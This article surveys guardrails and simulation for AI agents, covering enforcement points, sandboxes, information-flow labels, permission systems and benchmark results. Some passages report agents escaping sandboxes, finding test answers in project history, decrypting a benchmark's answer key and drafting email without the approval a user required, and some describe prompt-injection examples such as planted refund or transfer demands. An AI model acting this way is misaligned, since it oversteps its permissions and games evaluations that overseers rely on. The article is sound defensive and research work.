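# Guardrails and simulation for AI agents: limiting what agents can do and estimating risk before deployment

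## How agents act, how they can be limited, and what simulation is for

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, over many steps, to carry out a user's task. A language model alone only takes in and produces text. In an agent, other software treats part of the model's output as requests and carries them out by running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money. The US standards agency NIST drew a similar boundary in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which asked industry for advice on securing agents whose actions can leave "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself".

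People who deploy agents have two broad ways to keep those changes acceptable. One is guardrails, meaning any mechanisms that check or limit an agent's actions. The other is simulation, in which the agent works in an artificial setting so that its developers can see what it does and estimate how often it does harm before it gets access to real systems. A simulation is often the only safe place to find out whether a guardrail works, and some guardrails run small simulations themselves.

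### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the basic cycle of Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The program around the model assembles a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to run one command or use one service with given arguments, such as the file to open or the sum to pay. The program executes any tool call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again, until the model returns a message without a tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

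The model only proposes actions, such as editing a file or moving money out of a bank account, and another program carries them out. Many guardrails operate between these two steps. The loop is vulnerable because the results of tool calls enter the same prompt as the user's instructions and can steer what the model proposes next.

In an invented example, a small online shop runs an agent with three tools, which read orders, issue refunds and email customers. A customer writes that one of the two mugs in a €40 order arrived broken. In its first call, the agent fetches the order and finds that each mug cost €20. It refunds €20 in its second call and emails the customer in its third, then writes a closing message recording the case as settled.

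Suppose the model writes 200 instead of 20. If a chatbot made this mistake, it would produce a wrong sentence that someone could read and object to. An agent moves the money before anyone has read anything, then compounds the error by emailing the customer a promise of €200. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes both effects: a minor early error can cascade through later steps, and an attack that draws misleading text from a chatbot can make an agent execute unauthorised code or leak data. Reading the agent's final message does not solve the problem, because the message may truthfully report that the agent issued a refund.

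### Why agents take harmful actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and its examples come from an internal log of misbehaviour by its own agents. These examples show what can go wrong in software work, but not how often it does.

An agent overreaches when it does more than the user asked for or authorised, with no attacker involved. In one case from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of code), and the agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match them and issued a delete command. The shop's agent would overreach if it refunded both mugs and added a €10 voucher to appease the customer. Anthropic finds such actions hard to catch because they look like reasonable problem-solving that went further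 than the user authorised.

An agent can also make an honest mistake about scope. It might treat a database that colleagues depend on as a test copy or, in the shop, refund the wrong one of two customers named Anna Berg. Another case in the log falls between such a mistake and overreach. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's.

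In a prompt injection, an attacker tries to redirect an agent by planting instructions in content it reads. This works because language models operate directly on text and lack a formal way to distinguish instructions from data, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *AgentDojo*. For example, the shop's customer could write in the complaint form that the agent must refund the last ten orders and email a list of other buyers' addresses. Agents that face the public have an added difficulty because, as Michael and Roesner (2026) point out in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a customer-service agent serves many people with different goals and must not let any one of them determine its permissions. The authority to refund comes from the shop, not the customer.

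The remaining cause is a model that pursues a goal of its own. The shop's agent would be an example if it paid small refunds into an account for a purpose nobody had given it. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it checks every model it releases. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and identified the benchmark they were taking in order to decrypt its answer key. These actions served the assigned task in a sense, so they are closer to overreach. NIST, however, puts gaming a badly specified objective and pursuing a misaligned one in the same class of risk, and an observer who sees only the actions often cannot tell them apart. Both of Anthropic's posts predate a July 2026 BBC report, cited by Michael and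 Roesner, that Claude had escaped tests and hacked three organisations.

As Anthropic argues, blocking the action helps whatever the cause. The four causes leave out harm that the user wants, which Anthropic's later post treats as a separate risk, misuse by users. A customer who lies about a broken mug is an example of misuse, because the agent does its job correctly based on false information.

### Where a limit can sit

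The shop could place a limit at any of six points.

| Place | In the shop | Can the model ignore it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | The prompt forbids refunds above €50 | Yes |
| The set of tools | The agent has no tool for changing bank details | No |
| A policy at an enforcement point | A program rejects any refund above €50 | No |
| A sandbox | The agent's process can reach the order database and the mail server, and nothing else | No, unless the sandbox has a flaw |
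| A reviewer | An employee or a second model allows or refuses each refund | No, though its output may mislead the reviewer |
| Undo | The shop holds each refund for a day and can cancel it | No, though the action has already happened |

Only the instructions depend on the model's compliance. Codex's prompt includes a message that describes the sandbox and when to ask the user's permission, but the sandbox itself is separate software that restricts commands whether or not the model follows the message. Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, warn companies that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden", according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. Anthropic argues that, because models are probabilistic, training and other defences in the model also shape what an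 agent tends to do but not what it can do. A good model may still follow its instructions nearly all the time, and they take almost no effort to write, but they are a poor choice as the only safeguard against a hijacked agent taking money.

The simplest hard limit is the choice of which tools to give an agent. Anthropic says developers can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that writes to live systems. The design of each tool also matters. For example, if a refund tool takes an order number and an item and looks up the price itself, the model can't enter the wrong amount.

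An enforcement point is a program that sits between an agent and its tools and applies a permission policy, which is a set of rules for which tool calls to allow, refuse or send to a person. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend default-deny at this point, meaning that a call fails unless a rule permits it, and they consider this the most critical pattern in agent security. But a rule covers only what its author thought of and what a program can check. For example, a €50 limit on refunds stops a €200 refund but allows a €20 refund for a mug that arrived intact.

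A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, networks and credentials the agent can reach. It has to restrict both file and network access. Anthropic explains that a compromised agent with open network access could send out the login keys it finds on disk, and one with open file access could escape the sandbox and regain the network. A sandbox also restricts only what runs inside it. Bolin writes that Codex's sandbox applies to the command-line tool that comes with Codex, and that tools from outside providers have to enforce their own guardrails. For example, a shop that rents its refund tool from a payment company would rely on that company's guardrails.

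Reviewers decide case by case. The reviewer can be a person, who answers an approval prompt by allowing or refusing a single action before it runs. It can also be a second language model, called a model-based reviewer, as in Claude Code's auto mode. *OSGuard* (2026) describes how this works for agents that operate a computer's desktop. The reviewer receives the user's instruction, the current state of the interface and the proposed action, and labels the action allowed, unrelated or unsafe. If the action is allowed, it runs. Otherwise, the agent receives a short explanation and proposes a new action from the same state.

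The agent cannot skip such a review, but its justifications might sway the reviewer, so Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from its reviewing model. Anthropic believes that human reviewers pay less attention as permission prompts pile up. Its usage data showed people approving about 93% of the prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent, though that figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the commands were presumably harmless. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that the products tended either to ask for permission constantly or to rely on a model whose decisions users could barely see or control.

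Undoing an action is the fallback when the other limits fail, and how well it works depends on the action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) grades harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The shop can cancel a refund it has held for a day, but it cannot recall an email. Rittenhouse and Johnson advise keeping backups in storage that the agent's credentials cannot access. Backups help only if they are kept this way, because otherwise an agent that deletes the orders can delete the backups too.

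### Three uses of simulation

The most familiar use of simulation is testing an agent before release. Developers give the agent tasks and replace its real tools with simulated tools, which return plausible results without touching the real system. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes this for customer-service agents at Nubank, a digital bank. Batches of 100 simulated runs finished in under ten minutes and exposed failed tool calls before any customer encountered them. Tools with side effects returned synthetic responses, while read-only lookups could stay live. This setup did not test how the bank's underlying systems behave, including delays and lasting changes of state. In the shop, a fake refund tool that always reports success would show whether the agent asks for €20 or €200, but not that it pays twice when the real payment service is slow to answer.

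AgentDojo, a test environment built by Debenedetti and colleagues, goes further by keeping state. Its simulated inbox, calendar and bank account change as the agent acts, and ordinary code then checks them to determine whether the agent completed its task and whether an attacker achieved their goal. Other environments use a language model to simulate the tools. That is quicker to set up, but Debenedetti and colleagues object that an injected instruction might work on the simulator as well as the agent.

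Test writers pick hard cases on purpose, so their tests don't show how often an agent will misbehave in ordinary use. An agent that fails 30% of a hundred trick complaints might fail only one in ten thousand ordinary ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) forecast rates of misbehaviour with deployment simulation, the replay of past real conversations with a new model. They draw a random sample of conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and let the new model write the next response. The share of responses that graders flag for a given kind of misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the model is out, they run the same graders on real traffic to measure how far off the forecast was. The shop could do the same with last month's complaints,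 though replaying one response at a time may miss how a customer reacts to the new agent, or what state the orders were in that day.

A simulation can also preview a single action while the agent is at work. Qi and colleagues describe a world model, which predicts the outcomes of candidate plans, as one component of an agent, and *SafeMCP* (2026) builds a guardrail on similar look-ahead reasoning. Before the €200 refund ran, a preview would show an order with €40 paid and €200 returned, and the guardrail could refuse the call. Because the simulation is part of the defence here, a wrong prediction can directly let harm through or block a good refund, whereas a poor test environment causes harm by misleading the developers.

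How useful a simulation is depends on its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the real setting in the ways that affect behaviour. A test needs enough fidelity to reveal failures. A forecast also needs a realistic mix of situations, and a preview needs to show correctly what the one action being considered would do. Language models complicate this because they sometimes infer that they are being evaluated and behave differently, as Williams and colleagues note.

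### Measuring safety and usefulness together

Studies of guardrails often use four measures. The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that a check lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Attack success is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Task success is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes. Task success results must be labeled as measured with or without an attack, and AgentDojo reports both.

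Suppose the shop's agent proposes 1,000 tool calls in a trial, 20 of them dangerous and 980 harmless. A guardrail that blocks every call has a perfect safety score, with a false-negative rate of 0% and no successful attacks. But its false-positive rate is 100%, and the agent cannot complete any task, even looking up an order. A guardrail that allows every call blocks no harmless calls but lets all 20 dangerous ones through. A selective guardrail might miss 3 of the dangerous calls and block 49 of the harmless ones, for a false-negative rate of 15% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The shop needs both rates to compare it with another guardrail.

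*Trust No Tool* (2026) folds the pair into one score that penalises both extremes. With the share of malicious actions accepted, *AMR*, and the share of normal actions rejected, *RNR*, both in per cent, the score is

*G* = max(0, 100 − (ρ + ½) · *AMR* − 1½ · *RNR*),

where ρ sets the weight of accepted malicious actions. At ρ = 1 the selective guardrail scores 100 − 22.5 − 7.5 = 70, and both blocking everything and allowing everything score 0. The choice of ρ is a judgement about costs, and the paper prints the two underlying rates beside every score so that readers can apply their own.

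Some real defences have a milder version of the block-everything problem. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested PIGuard, a filter against prompt injection, with the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. PIGuard reduced the success rate of attacks with fixed wording from under 10% to 0.0%, but the agent's success rate on tasks without an attack also fell, from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks generated by AutoDojo still succeeded against the filter in 8.2% of cases.

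A guardrail's error rates also depend on the kind of violation it is tested on. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama-Guard-3-8B, a content-safety classifier, on two sets of violations. It missed 15% of a curated set while blocking 9% of harmless cases. On AgentDojo's prompt injections, it missed 46%, with a similar false-positive rate of 10%. A team that read only the first result would greatly overestimate its protection against prompt injections.

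Rates per action do not translate directly into rates per task. If a check has an independent 5% chance of wrongly blocking each harmless call, the chance of at least one wrong block is about 14% (1 − 0.95³) for a refund that takes three calls and 64% for a job that takes twenty. But an agent can often complete the task another way after a block, so evaluators have to measure task success separately. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) measures both first-try task success and policy violations. In its runs without guardrails, the same rules record violations without rejecting the calls, so violations are counted the same way in both conditions.

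*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) objects to scoring an agent only on whether it refuses or complies. It defines a safe action as one that accomplishes the user's intent, stays within the granted authority and is free of injected control. Refusing to pay for the broken mug fails the first condition, even if it looks cautious. The paper's stronger objection is that a refusal score cannot detect excess authority, which falls under the second condition. A €20 refund gets the same score whether the tool used can access every account in the shop or only that order.

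## Rules enforced outside the model, and what can be proved about them

An enforcement point can stop a €200 refund no matter why the model proposed it. Computer scientists worked out much of the theory behind such checks, including what the checks can and cannot guarantee, decades before language models existed.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, which says that a program or user should hold only the privileges its job requires. The shop's agent needs to refund items only on the order it is handling, so it should not hold a key to the whole payment account. They also call for complete mediation, which means checking every access to every protected object.

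Both principles are harder to apply to agents, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) explain in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. An agent that prepares a report from confidential records might process them locally or send them to a hosted service, and permission to do one does not cover the other. Someone therefore has to grant privileges before the agent has chosen the plan that determines which ones it needs. One tool call can also affect other services or agents, so it isn't obvious where all the checks belong.

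### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider analysed a monitor that follows a running program step by step and halts it before any step that would break a policy. The monitor has a record of past steps, but it cannot look ahead or compare the run with other possible runs. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens.

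The monitor has to decide from the steps so far, so it has grounds to halt the program only if those steps and the next one already break the policy, whatever would have followed. "The agent never refunds more than the customer paid" meets this condition, because a €200 refund on a €40 order breaks the rule at a definite step and no later step can undo that. "Every customer with a broken mug eventually gets a refund" doesn't meet it, because this is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. A refund still unpaid on day 30 might arrive on day 31, so the monitor never has grounds to halt the agent, and halting it would prevent the refund.

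If the shop promises refunds within 14 days, a monitor can detect a missed deadline on day 15, but stopping the agent does not pay the customer. The shop would also need a way to act on missed deadlines, such as a daily job that passes overdue claims to an employee. Schneider's result also means that an agent that does nothing satisfies any policy a monitor can enforce, so a proof about a guardrail is no evidence that the agent is useful.

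### Policy engines

A policy engine at an enforcement point decides whether to allow each tool call. With *Progent* (2025), developers add an enforcement point by wrapping the agent's list of tools in a single function. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), Progent's rules allow or forbid a tool under stated conditions and specify a fallback for blocked calls. People can write the rules by hand, or a language model can draft them for each user request.

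*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses attribute-based access control, which bases each decision on properties of the agent, the tool, the arguments and the session so far. A small client intercepts each call and forwards it to a central server, which allows it, denies it or sends it to a person for review. Connecting an agent takes about ten lines of code. The paper explains how to build such a system but reports no attack or task results, so it doesn't establish how well this one works.

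For the shop's agent, a policy with all three outcomes could look like this:

```
A refund is valid if
    the order belongs to the customer in this conversation,
    the amount is at most the price paid for the item, and
    the agent has not already requested a refund for the item.
```

ask     issue_refund    if the refund is valid and above €50
allow   issue_refund    if the refund is valid
deny    issue_refund    otherwise
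```

The engine checks the last three lines in order and applies the first that matches. It allows a €20 refund for a broken mug, refers a €120 refund for a teapot to an employee, and denies a €200 refund for a mug or any second refund for the same mug. The owner and the price must come from the order database. If the engine took them from the agent's own text, a hijacked agent could supply whatever facts the rule required.

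Rules like these are easy to write for refunds because the database already holds the right answer, but other tools have no such answer to check against. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that recommends trips, whose policy would have to list every destination and landmark. The system instead learns its rules from normal use, which it records during a staging phase. It generalises the inputs into patterns and builds a graph of the tool sequences that occurred. After staging, any sequence outside the graph counts as a violation. This assumes that nobody misleads the agent during staging, and that staging includes the unusual requests that real customers will make.

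*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge each proposed tool call and a fixed policy to decide whether to allow it. The model picks one value for each of five attributes: whether the user wants any action, whether the goal is clear, whether the action is risky, whether the tool serves the goal, and whether the request justifies the arguments. An ordered list of rules turns the five values into allow or deny, and the last rule denies any call that no earlier rule matched.

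In the main example, Alice asks her agent to refund Bob an overpayment of $1,500. The transaction history contains a note from an attacker, Eve, telling the agent to send $1,500 to her. If the agent proposes that transfer, the model labels it as a clear, risky action with the right kind of tool but unjustified arguments, because Alice never mentioned Eve. A rule that denies every call with unjustified arguments then blocks the transfer. The agent receives the reason for the denial and proposes a payment to Bob, which is allowed. A rule based only on the tool and the amount could not distinguish between the two transfers.

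The fixed rules are deterministic, but the model supplies their input values, which can vary between runs. Ma and colleagues ran 50 authorisation queries 20 times each, and MetaPermit gave the same verdict in all 20 runs for only 42% of the queries, compared with 32% when the same model issued verdicts directly. The model also reads earlier tool results, so an injection can reach it. In a harsher test, Ma and colleagues gave it 95 malicious calls with planted text that revealed the rules and told it which values to choose. The text changed the risk value to a permissive one in 16.8% of cases, but none of the calls got through, because the model still rated the arguments as unjustified every time. This is encouraging, though with only 95 calls the result is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 3%.

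### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control defends against injections by tracking where each piece of data came from and limiting what it can influence. Schneider's monitor cannot enforce this exactly, because it has access only to the run that happened. To determine whether an email influenced a refund, it would have to compare that run with one in which the email was worded differently. Information-flow designs therefore enforce a stricter condition that a monitor can check. They label data by origin, copy the label onto everything computed from it, and refuse any call whose labels break a rule. As a result, they wrongly refuse some calls that the labeled data did not influence.

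CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), divides the work between two language models. The planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program. The other reads untrusted content and fills in values, but it has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and keeps the labels attached to the values.

Suppose an employee tells the shop's agent to handle the complaint about order 1182 by refunding whatever arrived broken and replying to the customer. In the complaint email, the customer reports one broken mug but also tells the agent to refund the last ten orders and send other buyers' addresses.

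| Data | Origin | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The request and order number | Employee | Trusted |
| Text of the email | Customer | Untrusted |
| "Mug", extracted from the email | A model reading the email | Untrusted, inherited from the email |
| Items, prices and contact address for order 1182 | Order database | Trusted; the shop and this customer may read it |
| Other buyers' addresses | Order database | Trusted; only the shop may read it |

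The planning model writes its program before anyone opens the email: fetch order 1182, fetch the complaint, extract the broken item, refund that item, and write to the address on the order. The demand for ten more refunds arrives as text inside a value, and the program has no step to carry it out. If the employee's request had involved the address list, the list's label would still stop the agent from mailing it to the customer. At the refund step, the policy accepts an untrusted item name only if the item appears on the order, and the tool looks up the price.

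The labels cannot stop a customer who lies about the mug, because the program must use one value from the email, and that value may be false.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which keeps the ordinary agent loop and labels the planning model's context. Once the planner reads an untrusted email, its later proposed actions also count as untrusted, and the policy can refuse any with serious consequences. To keep the planner's context trusted, FIDES can store the email in a variable that the planner passes to a tool without reading the contents.

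Both designs work poorly when the user wants the agent to act on what it reads. If an employee says "do whatever the supplier's email asks", the supplier decides the plan, so a program written before the agent reads the email cannot include it.

### Sandboxes

Policy engines and label checks work on tool calls, so they don't cover what a program does after a call starts it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that attackers use this gap to reach a restricted tool through an approved one. For example, a coding agent with permission to run tests could write a test that uploads the company's source code, and the policy engine would record only an approved test command. A limit in the operating system applies to every process in the sandbox, however it started.

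NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, considers three limits mandatory. The sandbox should block network connections except to known destinations, because an open connection lets an attacker take data out or control the machine remotely. It should block writes outside the project folder, since some files there, such as a shell's startup file, run automatically later and outside the sandbox. It should also block writes to the agent's own configuration files, even inside the project folder. These files can contain commands that run without isolation, and a malicious one in a shared project affects everyone who copies the project. NVIDIA recommends that users have to edit these files by hand, with no option to approve the change through the agent.

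NVIDIA's red team also recommends keeping passwords and access keys away from the agent, running the sandbox in a virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel, and asking for approval every time an action would cross a boundary, rather than letting one approval cover later cases. The list is based on the team's experience of which attacks matter, and NVIDIA gives no figures for how many of them the limits stop.

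A sandbox restricts what an agent can reach but not how the agent uses it. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* describes an attempt by Amazon Web Services (AWS) to restrict both. Strands Box, a developer preview for recent Macs, locks the agent into an operating-system sandbox with four exits, for shell commands, Python code, outside tools and network traffic. A policy engine checks every action at these exits and records it in one shared history. A rule can therefore block outgoing web requests once the agent has read a file of customer data, whether it used a shell command or a Python script to read it. Other rules allow an agent to publish code only after the tests pass, or cap its payments at $100 a day. The agent holds only placeholders for configured keys, and the network exit swaps in the real ones, so an agent that leaks its settings does not reveal those keys.

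The rules are written in Dogwood, a policy language that AWS released in 2026. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), AWS's older language, Cedar, evaluates each request in isolation. Dogwood can also check whether something happened within a given period, how many times it happened, how many different values it involved, or what total it reached. AWS's automated reasoning tools for analysing Cedar policies do not work on these conditions about history. AWS also plans to add rules about what must eventually happen. By Schneider's result, a component that only refuses calls cannot enforce such rules, so AWS will need one that can also make required actions happen.

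### Security and task success on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a test environment by Debenedetti and colleagues, measures how well such guardrails stop attacks and how much they interfere with the user's tasks. Its four task suites cover office work, Slack messaging, travel and banking. The version that Ma and colleagues used contains 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill. The benchmark pairs each user task with attacker goals from the same suite, such as sending money to a stranger, for 949 pairs in all. It plants the attacker's text in data that the agent reads during the task, using five standard wordings that range from a bare instruction to a message made to look important. The agent can complete the user's task, the attacker's goal, both or neither.

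Ma and colleagues cite published AgentDojo results for Progent and CaMeL, two systems that compete with their own. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with almost no successful attacks, but used 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that model users pay for. These figures come from separate experiments, so they don't show which system is better.

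Ma and colleagues then ran CaMeL and MetaPermit on the same models, Qwen3-235B and MiniMax-M2.7. They added AgentDyn, an extension with 60 open-ended tasks in which instructions from third parties are sometimes useful. The rates below cover both benchmarks, and task success was measured while the agents were under attack.

| Guardrail | Attack success, Qwen | Task success, Qwen | Attack success, MiniMax | Task success, MiniMax |
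|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.49% | 62.37% | 2.85% | 62.77% |
| CaMeL | 0.46% | 42.21% | 0.27% | 25.83% |
| MetaPermit | 0.00% | 50.13% | 0.08% | 53.92% |

With Qwen, MetaPermit lowered the attack success rate by 26 percentage points and the task success rate by 12. With MiniMax, which resisted most attacks unaided, it lowered attack success by less than 3 points and task success by 9. The value of a guardrail thus depends heavily on the model it is used with. Ma and colleagues also count the runs in which the agent finished the task and the attack failed. With Qwen, the share was 50.1% with MetaPermit and 50.9% without any guardrail. MetaPermit turned successful attacks into failed tasks without increasing the share of runs that were both safe and successful. That is still a large gain if an attack empties a bank account and a failed task can be retried.

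CaMeL's low totals come partly from AgentDyn, where it completed no tasks under attack with either model. On AgentDojo's office tasks, CaMeL completed 74% with Qwen, compared with 65% for the unprotected agent. With MiniMax it completed 43%, compared with 83% unprotected. The results probably differ because CaMeL needs the model to write a complete, correct program before reading any data, and some models do this better than others. MetaPermit lost much less on the original AgentDojo, where it completed 69.4% of tasks with MiniMax, compared with 72.0% unprotected.

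MetaPermit had an advantage on AgentDojo, because its designers derived the five attributes from AgentDojo's tasks. On AgentDyn's shopping tasks, a Qwen agent protected by MetaPermit succeeded only 9% of the time, compared with 45% for the unprotected agent. The attacks also used fixed wordings, and AutoDojo has shown that attacks generated against a particular defence can succeed where fixed ones fail.

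### A policy checker with a proof

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built *LeanGuard*, an enforcement point whose decision procedure comes with a mathematical proof. They wrote it in Lean 4, a programming language that is also a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a proof). The agent proposes ordinary tool calls and never has to write Lean. LeanGuard collects the facts for each decision from the live database and its own record of earlier events.

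A policy has three kinds of rules. Permits mark actions as allowed in principle, requirements add conditions, and forbids block actions outright. The decision is

allow ⇔ (some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid holds) ∧ (no check fails with an error).

Under the last condition, a missing price leads to a refusal rather than a guess. Rules can refer to history in three ways: something held at the previous relevant event, something happened at least once, or something has held continuously since an earlier event. For example, the shop could require that the customer confirmed this exact refund at least once and that the agent looked up the order first. All three refer only to the past, so LeanGuard's policies are among the safety properties that Schneider's monitor can enforce.

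The proof connects the program that evaluates a policy to the policy's meaning in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Sankar and colleagues defined that meaning separately from the program and proved that, for every policy and every possible history, the program returns true exactly when the history satisfies the policy's logical formula. So whenever LeanGuard returns "allow", the decision formula above holds. This rules out a class of bugs that testing can easily miss, such as a time window that is off by one event. The proof does not establish that the formula expresses what the shop intended.

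Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations with simulated customers in retail, air travel and telecoms. They wrote 45 rules covering the parts of the benchmark's written policies that a check on tool calls can enforce. Five Qwen models each attempted 278 tasks, giving 1,390 conversations per condition. Without a guardrail, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden tool calls, in 28 conversations. With LeanGuard they carried out none, which was guaranteed because the count uses the same rules that LeanGuard enforces.

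| Condition | Forbidden calls carried out | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | At least 33 | 72.7% |
| LeanGuard, bare refusal | 0 | 68.9% |
| LeanGuard, refusal with the broken rule and a hint | 0 | 70.9% |

The loss with a bare refusal is statistically significant (p = 0.007). With hints, the remaining loss of about 25 tasks could be due to chance (p = 0.21). Task success with hints fell from 73.9% to 66.0% in retail but rose slightly in the other two domains. A retail rule stricter than the benchmark's policy may explain part of the retail loss.

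Lean can also search for a corrected call and prove that the policy allows it. In replays of 252 refusals caused by a wrong argument, it found one for 88, usually in about two milliseconds. Most of the corrected calls sent a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received these corrections, so the effect on task success is unknown.

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on DTap, a newer attack benchmark than AgentDojo. LeanGuard cut the success rate of attacks placed directly in the prompt from 57.9% to 5.9%, and of attacks hidden in tool results from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the agents in this test had no permission to change anything, and their success rate on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The telecoms results give a fairer picture, because the harmless tasks in that domain rarely require changes. There, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%,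 and task success stayed at 75%.

### Three conditions on the guarantee

LeanGuard's proof protects the shop only if the policy is right, every consequential action goes through the enforcement point, and the facts read there are true. The same conditions apply to every system above, including those with no proof.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* notes that Progent's guarantees depend on hand-written rules, which people easily get wrong. It also warns that because Progent can update its rules during a task, an injected instruction in a tool result might loosen them. A language model drafted LeanGuard's formal rules, and people corrected them. A second model, acting as judge, then flagged 88 conversations in which LeanGuard with hints had allowed every call. On inspection, some involved requirements that nobody had formalised, and in others the judge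 was wrong.

Some harm never passes through a check on tool calls. In the 289 attacks that succeeded despite LeanGuard on DTap, it never allowed a call that changed anything. The harm was in what the agent said, such as a wrong bill amount or a request for card details on a false pretext. In Strands Box, the policy engine neither checks nor records the agent's use of files that the user grants to it directly. An operator can also misconfigure a sandbox. Closing more of these routes requires more software that must be free of bugs, and Marc Brooker of AWS acknowledged to Help Net Security that a bug in Strands Box's interpreters could let an agent bypass the policy.

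The facts a rule relies on can be out of date. InfoQ recounts AWS's example of an agent with a $5,000 limit that requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. A rule that adds up completed transfers gets a total of zero each time and allows all three. A rule that adds up requested transfers blocks the third. The shop's policy counts requested refunds for the same reason, and LeanGuard records a call before running it so that a retry cannot repeat a payment whose outcome is still unknown. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar problem with delays, where a message can sit in a queue until after someone has withdrawn the approval for it.

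Facts about consent are even weaker. LeanGuard requires a record that the customer confirmed an action, but its proof does not cover the step that turns a conversation into that record. In the τ²-bench tests, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen, and it wrongly produced confirmations in some of the flagged conversations.

### What existing permission systems offer users

The policies so far mostly belong to whoever deploys the agent. Between April and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner examined 21 papers and projects on systems that let individual users set permissions. Twelve of the systems aimed for little user effort, eleven for a formal specification of the policy, and twelve for deterministic enforcement, but none fully achieved all three.

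The aims conflict. Users can state rules most easily in plain language, but a program cannot enforce such a rule until something, usually a language model, translates it. Five of the twelve low-effort systems also had deterministic enforcement and two had formal specifications, but none had both. AC4A came close. It lets users state permissions in plain language or pick them from a list, but it doesn't formally define its resource types. Prudentia, which also came close, builds on FIDES and adds user control, but it prompts users frequently.

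None of the 21 proved that its enforcement code was correct. Two formally analysed their designs but did not verify the programs. Michael and Roesner argue that proving enforcement code correct is worth the effort because the code is a small part of an agent, yet everything the agent does depends on it. LeanGuard, which appeared after their review, includes such a proof for its decision procedure. But the deploying company supplies the rules, so LeanGuard doesn't make it easier for users to set their own.

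Most of the surveyed systems also treat a permission as final once the user has given it. Only six clearly let users change or revoke one later, and two of these allow it only between sessions.

The five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried do better on this point, though with odd exceptions. In the Claude chatbot, a user can set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Even with "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed the call marked as needing no approval. When asked why, the chatbot answered that it had inferred permission from the request. Users could prevent this only by revoking access to the tool. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, did not let users withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it, and old sessions kept that access when reopened.

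OpenAI's products handled permissions differently. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT required approval for every action that had a permission setting, and users could not give approval in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail there without approval, although chat mode required permission for the same access. Codex had an explicit switch, off by default, for its model-based reviewer. The switch applied to all tools at once, so a user could not have the reviewer handle file edits while deciding on emails personally.

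## Benchmark tests of written instructions and of models that review actions

An enforcement point can apply only rules that a program can check. For other rules, people who deploy agents write instructions for the agent or have a second model review its actions. Neither method comes with a proof that it works, so the evidence for both is error rates on test cases. Those rates vary widely with how researchers choose the cases.

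### Limits that exist only in writing

An agent that follows the principle of least privilege picks the weakest tool that will do the job. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this when nothing forces them to. They built 544 simulated scenarios with six tools each. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to record that an employee has a new manager. Three standard tools make the change through the normal HR process, with its checks and notifications. Three more powerful tools make the same change in other ways, such as writing directly to the employee database. Any of the six can complete the task alone, so the agent never needs a powerful one. But the first call to each standard tool returns a temporary error, such as a notice that the service is down for maintenance, while the powerful tools work at once.

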